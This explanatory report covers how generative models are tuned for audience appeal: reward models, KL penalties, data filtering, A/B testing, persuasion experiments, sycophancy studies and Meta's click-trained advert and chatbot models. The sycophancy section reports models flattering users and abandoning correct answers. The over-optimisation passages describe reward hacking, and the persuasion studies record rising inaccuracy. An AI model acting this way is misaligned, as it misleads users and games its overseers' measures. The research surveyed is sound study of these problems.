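# Optimising generated content for audience appeal, and the limits set by training data

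## What is optimising for appeal, and where can it enter a model?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or video after learning from a large collection of examples. Optimising for appeal means adjusting such a model, or choosing among its outputs, so that an audience responds better. Appeal covers any positive response that someone can measure, such as a click, a video watched to the end, a high rating, or a vote for one chatbot answer over another. Broadcasters and advertisers used audience figures and test screenings to optimise for appeal long before generative models existed. Now the measured response can go directly back into the program that writes the next script.

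A model's output depends on the past content it learned from and on what people have rewarded since. Much of the disagreement over whether generated content will become more captivating, or more alike, is about how much each of these matters. Understanding that disagreement requires a rough idea of how developers train a model.

### Pretraining and post-training

Models are first pretrained to imitate existing content. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of existing text, and the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable, repeating this across trillions of tokens. Image and video models of the common "diffusion" type learn to recover a picture from a copy with noise added. Neither training goal includes whether anyone liked the original, so when a language model is pretrained, each word of a parking regulation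 counts as much as each word of a bestseller.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of this stage's output. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with only pretraining, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and calendar trivia about 2009, roughly as a web page containing the phrase might. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

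That further training is called post-training. Some of it is still imitation, in which developers have the model copy the format of well-made answers to questions. Some of it rewards correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics. Appeal enters mainly through what Lambert calls preference fine-tuning, whose best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the model produces whole answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that score well. It also learns what to avoid, which it cannot learn directly by imitating good answers.

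No company can ask a person to score every answer during training, so developers build a substitute called a reward model. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a second model that gives every answer a number, r. The usual fitting rule, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that the gap between two numbers determines how often people choose the higher one:

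P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have the same score, people choose each half the time. With a gap of 1 between the scores, they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this step when training InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard. Once fitted, the reward model can score new answers without more human judgments.

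### The objective and its penalty

If training simply pushed the reward as high as it would go, the model might find answers that exploit errors in the reward model, a risk that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for adding a penalty. The standard objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage began. E is an average over prompts and over the answers that π gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. In words: earn as much reward as possible, minus a charge for drifting from the starting point.

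Developers usually calculate the penalty token by token. For each token, it is β times the natural logarithm of the new probability minus that of the old one, so a token that has become ten times as probable adds about 2.3β. A token that has become less probable reduces the total, though on average the penalty cannot fall below zero. The penalty is largest where the new model favours something that the old one almost never produced.

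A large β keeps the model close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further away to gain reward. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats this as a problem of "KL-regularized control". The problem has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model writes a plain slogan 90% of the time and a flashy one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The flashy slogan's share rises to about 11% at β = 10, 23% at β = 1, and 94% at β = 0.2.

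As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer that the reference model was able to give. The restriction to answers the reference model could give affects what training data can rule out, because the rule multiplies old probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Real language models give almost every string of words some minute probability, so little is strictly impossible, but an answer with odds of one in a trillion will not turn up during training to be rewarded.

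### Four places where appeal can enter

A bookshop might order a ten-second video advert from a generative model, with a line of text to go above it. Appeal can shape that advert through past content, rewards in training, the choice between versions, and the platform's ranking once the advert is published.

Developers collect content that has already been filtered, because somebody thought each clip worth making and keeping online, and clips that found an audience tend to get copied and imitated. Developers then filter it again. For its video model *Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance removed clips with low aesthetic quality, poor composition or hardly any movement, and kept only the clip with the best quality score from each cluster of near-duplicates. The training set for *Lens* (2026), an image model, excluded every picture that scored below 3 on an automatic aesthetic predictor, along with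 blurred, watermarked and badly exposed ones, leaving about 800 million images. *ContentV* (2025) used a loose filter for pretraining, then a stricter one, based on looks and motion, to pick a million clips for fine-tuning.

These filters are proxies for what viewers would find good-looking and don't measure popularity directly, so the bookshop's video may look glossy even if no one trained the generator on clicks. Visual appeal was not the only basis for selection. ByteDance also reduced the number of clips in over-represented categories and looked for more in rare ones.

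During post-training, rewards can shape the adverts a model generates. Seedance's RLHF used several reward models to improve the naturalness of motion, structural coherence and visual fidelity. *AgenticGen* (2026) applies reward guidance to advertising video. For advert text, the reward can come from audience behaviour. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of past adverts that differed only in wording and counted the one with the higher click rate as "preferred". The equations are the same whether the preference comes from a paid rater or from the clicks of thousands of users.

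Then a person or a reward model chooses among the outputs. The generator might produce eight versions of the advert, of which the shop keeps two. To choose between those two, the shop can run an A/B test: split viewers at random into two groups, show each group a different version, and compare the click rates. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the versions. Developers use the same test on whole models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven-day tests of successive chat models at Meta.

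Selection of this kind is easy to overlook because it does not have to change the model. A company that builds twenty versions for unrelated reasons and releases the one with the most clicks has optimised for clicks, even though clicks were never part of any training reward. The KL penalty does not restrain that choice because it applies only during training.

Ranking is the last stage. When the advert is published, a recommender system, the software that chooses which items each user sees, predicts who will respond and shows it to them. Meta's delivery system favours the variants of an advert that perform best, so one of the two versions the shop kept may get most of the views. Ranking changes neither the advert nor the generator, but the resulting views and clicks become data for the next reward model, and the clips that did well become more likely to be used in the next round of pretraining.

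Evidence about one of these four does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, an experiment on a platform's ranking can show how ranking affects what people see without showing how a click reward would affect a model's writing.

### Engagement, approval and benefit

People use "what the audience wants" to mean at least three different things. Engagement is what people do, such as clicking, watching, replying and coming back. Approval is what they say they like, through ratings, thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Benefit is whether the content left them better off. For the bookshop's advert, engagement is a tap on the video, and approval is a viewer saying in a survey that the advert was charming. The benefit, if there is one, is an evening with a good book, which server logs don't record.

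Engagement and approval are therefore proxies, which people measure because they can't directly measure what they care about. One proxy can also stand in for another. Jiang and colleagues point out that click rate stands in for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. A purchase benefits the shop but only probably benefits the buyer, so it is in turn a proxy for the buyer's benefit.

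Engagement is a flawed proxy for what people want because people do things for reasons they would not endorse. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked.

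*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of users whose preferences conflict with one another. In the model, engagement tracks people's real interest well on some platforms and for some kinds of content, but diverges from it on others for structural reasons. This result is theoretical, and the model assumes that users don't change, so it does not cover habit formation. Single signals can also be ambiguous. One signal Nie and colleagues used was whether a user carried on chatting within ten minutes of a reply. People do that when a reply delights them, and presumably also when it missed the point and they have to ask again.

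Optimising for approval helps with these problems but does not fix them all. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, found that ranking news by stated preferences was a promising complement to ranking by engagement. Participants tended to think that engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms, though this is their impression, not a measurement of what the platforms did.

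But what people say they want depends heavily on how they are asked, as *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) argues. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced angry and partisan content but may have increased content that agreed with users' existing views. RLHF has a further gap between the people who compare answers, often paid raters in a controlled setting, and the people who later use the model.

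A proxy that is good enough for casual use can still fail when a model is trained hard against it. Lambert describes the usual pattern, called over-optimisation, in which real quality rises with the reward for a while, then levels off and falls while the reward keeps climbing. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model earns more reward on new prompts as well as old, but the reward doesn't quite measure what people wanted. Early chat models showed over-optimisation in their stock phrases, padding and constant apologies. A larger β reduces the damage but slows the gains, and it doesn't make the proxy more accurate.

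### The training cutoff, and two ways to count variety

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no content entered its training data. The effective cutoff for a particular subject can be earlier than the stated one, because the data may contain little about that subject from the months just before the stated cutoff.

Whether content is becoming more alike depends on whether one measures variety for each person or across a group. If Ana reads only crime novels, Ben only romances and Chloe only histories, a recommender system might steer all three to the same two genres, crime and romance. Individual diversity, the variety within one person's reading, would then double from one genre to two. Collective diversity, the variety across the whole group, would drop from three genres to two, because nobody would read history any more. A company that tracked only the average number of genres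 per reader would record an increase in diversity and miss the collective decline.

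## Does a more capable content generator optimise for appeal by itself?

A more capable generator makes fewer mistakes and can produce a wider range of content. People disagree about whether its output will also move towards what audiences like when nobody has trained it for that. Some say it won't, because ability and aims are independent. Others expect a partial effect, because people kept and copied the content they enjoyed, so a model that imitates past content will pick up some of its appeal. A more practical view is that owners of capable generators have good reason to tune them to an audience, so somebody will, whatever the model does on its own.

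### Ability without an aim

*The Superintelligent Will*, a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known case that ability and aims are separate. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A system could therefore be very good at working out what would delight an audience without aiming to delight it.

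Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not settle what usually happens. It could still be true even if every training method that made models more capable also strengthened their tendency to please people. Answering the question for content generators requires an argument about how developers train them.

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by a writer using the name janus, argues that a language model with only pretraining is better thought of as a simulator of text than as an agent with goals of its own. Given the start of a document, the model continues it as documents of that sort tend to continue. It will therefore write charmingly when continuing a fraudster's letter, but not when continuing the minutes of a drainage committee. On janus's view, the wish to charm belongs to the fraudster in the text, not to the model.

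A more capable model imitates its training data more accurately. Suppose that one bedtime story in a hundred in the training data is good enough for children to ask for it again. A weak model can't write one. As the model improves, the share of such stories in its output should rise towards one in a hundred and then stop, because a model that wrote them half the time would be a poor predictor of its training data. The improved model is able to write them more often, but only with further training or a different prompt, perhaps one that opens with the name of a prize for children's books.

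This argument covers only pretraining. The chatbots most people use have also had post-training, so their behaviour can't show what a model does by itself. To find that out, researchers need copies of models saved before post-training, which only some developers publish.

### Appeal inherited from past content

The scholar Roland Meyer argues that image generators inherit their appeal from existing pictures. According to Marcus Bösch's summary, reproduced in *New genres are emerging that exploit cognitive and moral resources*, the standard for an AI-generated image is other images already in circulation, much more than the real world. Developers train generators on billions of pictures from online platforms and reward them for matching what viewers expect to see. The resulting pictures look right because they look familiar. Meyer calls this "platform realism", building on a term from Jacob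 Birken.

Popularity gets into training data partly through repetition. If people repost ten of a hundred photos of a village fête fifty times each, a collection of all the originals and reposts will contain 600 files, and 510 of them (85%) will show one of the ten favourites. Developers can undo this by discarding near-duplicates, as ByteDance did for Seedance 1.0, which would bring the favourites in this example back down to 10%. But removing duplicates doesn't remove imitations. If the favourites all show a child with an ice cream at sunset, and photographers respond by taking hundreds of similar pictures, each new picture counts as an original.

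A model that only imitates should produce content about as appealing as its training examples, including the unappealing ones, whereas training for appeal can push a model past them. *How reality turns to slop*, an openly speculative essay, calls such output "hyperpalatable", by analogy with food that manufacturers fill with salt, fat and sugar, and gives the example of a generated kitten that may be cuter than a real one. The essay attributes much of this to training, arguing that cuteness and symmetry are easy to measure, so RLHF is likely to increase them even if no developer intends it. It adds that generated pictures can show things that don't exist, so some will be more extreme than any photograph just by chance.

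Chance variation among outputs is enough to produce appealing content if people then pick out the extreme ones. Meyer describes AI images as "disposable by design", because producers generate dozens to find one that engages and hardly anyone sees the rest. Even where his description fits the images that appear online, their appeal may come from this selection rather than from the training data. Meyer interprets how images look and spread, but doesn't measure how much training and selection each contribute.

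### Owners with a reason to optimise

The forecast of continuous testing is that a company will run a feed of generated short videos and connect the generator to a program that makes small changes to its settings, such as how bright the colours are, how cute the animals are or how often the scene changes. The program would A/B test each change, keep it if people watch for longer, and then try another. Nobody would have to understand why a change works, and some of the settings may be numbers inside the model that have no obvious meaning. With enough viewers, the company could run separate tests for every age group or subculture, and in the most ambitious version for every person.

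How fast this could go depends on the size of the audience. A common rule of thumb for the number of viewers needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of viewers who respond now and d is the smallest improvement worth detecting. The 16 reflects two conventions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real improvement. If 5% of viewers finish a clip and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 5.5%, it needs about 30,000 viewers in each group. A platform with ten million viewers a day could run more than 150 such tests daily on separate audiences, while a shop with a thousand visitors a day would need two months for one. No single person watches enough clips for a test at that precision, so tuning to an individual has to draw on what similar people did.

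A start-up called Kaon AI takes a different approach to tailoring content to individuals. It generates new video in real time around the choices a user makes, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). Kaon's chief executive, Jay Dang, argues that a recommender system can't help a user if nobody ever made the right video. Dang is promoting his own company's product, and PYMNTS gives no figures on whether viewers stay longer.

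This forecast is about what the owners of models will do, so evidence about what models do when left alone can't refute it. It does depend on owners gaining more than they spend. Meta has already moved partly in this direction, by using clicks to train a model that writes advert text and by testing chat models on live users. For other companies the incentive may be weaker than it looks. The computing time for every generated clip costs money, advertisers may not want to appear beside it, and a company paid by subscription earns less from an extra hour of viewing than one paid by advertising.

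### Persuasion from scale, training and prompts

Persuasion and appeal both depend on how an audience responds, although somebody can enjoy a conversation and keep their opinion. Researchers studying persuasion have varied a model's size and its training separately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

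To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave the same conversational training to open models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each tenfold increase in pretraining computing added 1.83 points of persuasion. Among models post-trained by their developers, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.50 points. That is more than the 3.19 points the overall trend predicts from using a hundred times more computing.

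The researchers also tried two ways of directly making models more persuasive. They trained open Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They also fitted a reward model to 56,283 conversations to predict changes in people's opinions, then used it at each turn to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues class both methods as post-training, although the second only selects among replies and doesn't change the model that writes them.

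| What changed | Change in persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in pretraining, all models | +1.59 | Higher in larger models, where post-training was the same |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.32 | Down 2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26, possibly chance | Up 4.89 points |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 | Down, for example from 78% with other prompts to 62% in the newer GPT-4o |
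| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | Down 12.53 points |

At their most effective, post-training raised persuasiveness by 51% and prompting by 27%. The persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9 when the reward model chose its replies, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The reward model added only 0.63 points on average to models with their developers' own post-training, perhaps because their replies varied less and there was less to choose from. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which the more ambitious forecasts rely on, added 0.43 points.

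The models trained to imitate successful conversations gained almost nothing, which counts against the idea that a model picks up appeal by copying appealing examples. Some of those conversations may have worked because the participant was easily swayed, and imitation copies all the words, whether or not they made a difference. A reward model learns from failures as well as successes, so it has a better chance of finding what mattered. However, nine thousand conversations are very few compared with a pretraining set, so a model could still pick up substantial appeal from imitation at that larger scale.

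The loss of accuracy seems to come from how the models persuaded. They were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

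*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. The models beat randomly recruited people by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. In a further experiment, 43 of them came back after practising against the AI and reading what it would have said in their place, and they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

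The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to a message length and speed similar to the coached debaters'. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated the conversations 6.4 points less enjoyable. So the AI's appeal, like its persuasiveness, seems to have depended partly on how much it could say.

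In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7p. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to make a new donation decision about four and a half months later, and neither effect was detectable. The AI's effect on opinions lasted slightly better, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but the human persuaders' effect had vanished by then.

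In both papers, the models had instructions to persuade. The experiments show that the ability to persuade grows with scale, and that training and prompting can add at least as much. They can't show whether a larger model persuades people when nobody has asked it to.

### Sycophancy and model size

Sycophancy comes closer to such a test, because users rarely ask a model to flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Early findings suggested that larger models are more sycophantic. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that larger language models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) measured this in Google's PaLM models, using questions about politics and philosophy that have no correct answer. Agreement with the user's stated view rose by 19.8% between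 the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models, and by a further 10.0% between the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter models.

Agreement rose with size both in the original PaLM models and in the versions with instruction tuning, which is post-training to follow requests. The tuning raised it further at every size. The increase in the original models could mean that models learn to please by themselves, but the simulators account could also explain it. In ordinary writing, a person who opens with strong conservative views usually gives conservative answers later, so a better imitator will continue the text that way more often.

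Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training on these preferences could therefore increase sycophancy.

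More recent results on model size conflict. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) gave models difficult maths problems along with a wrong hint, and the stronger models followed the hint more often. GPT-3.5 never followed it on the hard problems, though it did 24–32% of the time on easier ones. The paper argues that a model needs some skill to build a plausible route to a wrong answer. However, its closest analysis of how this happens is based on eight failures in which the strongest model worked out the right answer, pointed out that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hint's answer anyway, which doesn't look much like skilful rationalisation.

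*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the opposite among small open models that score pictures of fantasy characters. Larger models gave flattering scores less often, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and frequency. However, the reported p-value implies a sample of only about six models, and inflating a score is a different behaviour from repeating somebody's political views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) still describes sycophancy as tending to rise with scale, citing Perez and others, but results like these make it hard to state as a general rule. Developers also change how sycophantic a model is between versions, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

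Studies that follow one model through its training reveal more about what it does by itself. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 published checkpoints, or saved copies, from five families of models. Every model with only pretraining already deferred to a claim in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent at that stage, but present in every model that had been through post-training.

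*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and concluded that it arises mainly in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which models imitate sample answers. Preference fine-tuning, which comes later, contributed less. The two papers' findings are compatible if models learn to give way by copying sample conversations in which a polite assistant apologises. In that case, a good deal of the sycophancy in these models is inherited from training data and began without any reward for approval. All three are open models, and the companies with the most capable systems don't publish the intermediate versions needed for the same check.

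### Demand for AI video

Several companies have tested public appetite for AI video more directly by releasing it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a video model and a social app for using it on 30 September 2025. OpenAI described the model as more realistic and easier to control than earlier ones. The app had a vertical feed like TikTok's, and people could scan their own faces to appear in generated clips. It soon reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

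The interest didn't last. *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* reports estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures of about 3.3 million downloads in November and 1.1 million in February. New downloads fell by 32% in December, when most apps do well, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, and the product has been unavailable since 26 April. The app earned an estimated $2.1 million from in-app purchases over its lifetime.

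OpenAI gave no reason when it announced the closure, and later explanations focus on cost. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that the app used too much computing. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora. Thurrott's *OpenAI is killing its Sora video generator* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that employees were surprised by how much computing the project received without clear evidence of demand. Barrington and Farid (2026), in *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale*, cite an estimate of $15 million a day for generating videos but do not give its source. If that estimate is roughly right, one day of video generation cost about seven times the app's total revenue from users.

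Barrington and Farid, who study digital forgeries, also blame harmful content and fading novelty. They say they lost interest themselves after teasing each other with a handful of videos. The download figures are consistent with fading interest, but downloads count new users, who tend to decline after any successful launch, and don't measure how long the remaining users watched. The figures do show that a very capable generator can attract millions of people without sustaining the business. They are not evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had spent years tuning Sora on what people watched.

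OpenAI may not have finished with the model. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the shutdown as part of cuts to "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity. In October 2026 PYMNTS, citing The Information, said OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. The start-up's founders include Sora's former research lead. A film-maker who pays for a tool and discards most of its output is a different source of demand from a viewer scrolling through a feed.

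Meta moved in the other direction. It had launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips, inside its Meta AI app in September 2025. Social Media Today reported that by February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico and citing "strong early traction". As evidence, Meta said that content generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. But users had no simple way to make such videos there before September, so the increase is weak evidence of sustained interest. The figure also measures what people made, not what they watched. Barrington and Farid call the reception of Vibes lacklustre but give no figures.

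AI clips may do better when they compete with everything else in a mixed feed. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account for its *AI Slop Report*, with data from October 2025, and sorted the first 500 Shorts by hand. It judged 104 of them (21%) to be AI-generated. Kapwing repeated the exercise on a new TikTok account for *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, with data from May 2026, and counted 294 of 500 videos (59%) as "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality generated content.

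Those percentages come from two new accounts, with no history of likes for the ranking to use. A random sample of the same number of clips from each platform would have a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But each platform chose the clips in sequence for one viewer, so the true uncertainty is larger and can't be calculated from the counts. Staff looked for obvious signs of AI generation, which would miss the most convincing fakes, and "low-quality" is a matter of taste. The counts were also taken seven months apart, which is another reason not to conclude that TikTok shows three times as much AI content as YouTube. Kapwing also has a commercial interest in attention, although it publishes its method.

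Even a perfect count of such clips would not explain why they appear as often as they do. Kapwing says it can't tell whether YouTube's ranking favours them or people are just uploading many of them. Supply or demand also varies widely between categories. In its larger TikTok sample, of 10,742 videos featured on popular tag pages, Kapwing classed 57.4% of the videos in the children's category as slop, compared with 1.3% in fashion.

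Some generated videos get many views. Kapwing found an Indian channel, Bandar Apna Dost, with 2.07 billion views for more than 500 videos, an average of up to about four million each. Most of the videos show a realistic monkey in human situations, often with variations on the same set-up. This result doesn't require a model trained on engagement, because a person can publish many variations and let the platform's ranking find the ones that attract viewers. The total also doesn't show whether the channel has a loyal audience or a very large number of people each watched once.

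Snap, the company behind Snapchat, decided in 2026 to stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed. It said it wanted to keep the feed for "authentic creativity from real people", according to The Decoder's *Snap and LinkedIn are fighting back*. Videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools can still appear there, with a label. Snap released no viewing figures for the excluded videos, but if viewers had ignored them, a ranking system based on engagement should have pushed them down without a special rule. Perhaps the videos did well enough on engagement, but Snap judged them bad for the service and so had a reason to give up some engagement. They may equally have been arriving faster than the system could rank them.

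## What changes in a model's output when it is trained on engagement?

Live tests show that training a model on engagement usually raises engagement. The gains have been a few per cent in adverts, and some reached nearly a fifth in a social chatbot. The tone and format of the output also change. When developers train too hard, the output becomes repetitive or gimmicky and engagement stops rising. Nearly all of this evidence comes from employees of Meta, ByteDance and Kuaishou. Few outsiders could run tests on this scale, but these companies profit from the clicks and decide which results to publish.

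### Adverts trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new wordings for adverts. A bookshop might enter a line inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book, receive several versions, and run up to five of them. When Meta launched the tool in 2023, it used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate sample rewrites. A larger model had written these samples, following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". A later version was also trained on samples by human writers. Jiang and colleagues trained that version further on clicks and called the result AdLlama.

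Advertisers were already running several human-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues used these adverts to build about 7 million pairs for their reward model, keeping only English texts with at least 2,000 views. Meta's software was already showing the better-performing texts more often, so some of the differences in click rate may reflect who saw each text.

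On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training averages over a huge number of examples, so even this slight advantage can add up to something useful, but small errors in the same direction can add up too. To limit such errors, Jiang and colleagues included the usual KL penalty in the training objective, and added a penalty for every token because the model tended to write too much. Even so, after a certain amount of training, the text became irrelevant or repetitive while the reward kept rising. They chose which saved copy of the model to release using a second reward model, fitted to different data, and a small set of human comparisons.

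In a ten-week test from 16 February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 variations in total. The click rate across all their new adverts seeking an immediate response was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% without it, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The reported standard error implies a plausible range for the increase from under 1% to about 13%. A cruder comparison, which didn't adjust for the advertisers' past results, gave rates of 3.44% and 3.04%, a 13% increase. AdLlama probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

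Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 each instead of 16.8, although they didn't create more adverts. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more variations also give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which may account for some of the extra clicks. The advertiser gains either way, but the test can't show how much more attractive a typical AdLlama sentence is.

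The test used clicks as a proxy for purchases, so it doesn't show that anyone sold more books. Jiang and colleagues trained the model in a single round on old human-written adverts, so it never learned from how people responded to the adverts it wrote. They suggest that further rounds could help it keep up with trends, or even discover new ones. They warn that adverts that perform well may be less creative, and that a platform needs to consider variety across all its adverts.

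### How Meta trained a social chatbot

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta developed 15 versions of the model that plays these characters, from January 2024 to April 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. The researchers call the process CharacterFlywheel because each version's conversations supply training data for the next.

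A cycle starts with a sample of recent conversations. Meta removes near-duplicates and limits any single character to 3% of the sample, so a few popular characters don't dominate. Annotators then read a conversation, or hold one themselves, and choose the more engaging of two replies. Meta fits a preference model to these choices, and several user-signal models to what real users did, such as continuing to chat or giving a thumbs-up.

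In the next step, rejection sampling, the developers generate several replies to each real message, score them, and keep the best one if it passes a threshold. They then train the chatbot, which starts from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to imitate the replies they kept. After a small round of fixes for safety and style, they use reinforcement learning to push it towards replies that the preference model scores highly. If the new version looks better in offline checks, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test against the current one, typically with 10% of traffic for each.

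Although the goal was engagement, the main reward was a form of approval, based on the choices of trained annotators who judged for Meta how engaging each reply was. The developers used user behaviour mostly to select replies for the model to imitate and to choose which version to release. They had tried rewarding predicted user behaviour directly, but concluded that a chatbot could exploit that reward too easily.

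A thumbs-up can be a misleading sign of quality. Users often ignore a clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that follows, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups scores long answers above useful questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the bot is thanking them and wishing them good night, which encourages flattery and therefore sycophancy. Some kinds of conversation also attract more positive reactions than others, so a reward model can predict thumbs-ups well by recognising a romantic role-play or a request for a picture, without judging the quality of the reply.

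Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once, though the report doesn't specify the unit, such as messages or minutes. A new version could raise breadth by bringing occasional users back on more days, or depth by getting people who already chat to chat more.

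Seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch raised both breadth and depth, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Most of these gains were statistically significant. Version 11, for instance, raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Total engagement also grew over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues don't attribute all of that growth to the models.

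Better writing, pictures and more recent training prompts all contributed to the gains. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. In version 10, the chatbot began sending pictures without being asked, which, together with other improvements, added a further 2.1%. Using recent training prompts also made a large difference. Meta trained two copies of one model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The reward models also became outdated, which is one reason Meta kept collecting new comparisons.

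### What happened to the replies

Nie and colleagues tracked the style of the replies across all 15 versions using simple counts and classifications by another language model.

| Feature of the replies | Change from version 1 to version 15 |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | From about 45% to 60% of replies |
| Preachy tone | From about 25% to under 18% |
| Long, unformatted blocks of text | From over 10% to under 5% |
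| Emojis | Share of replies containing one about 3.4 times as high |
| Length | Little change, at roughly 50–65 tokens |

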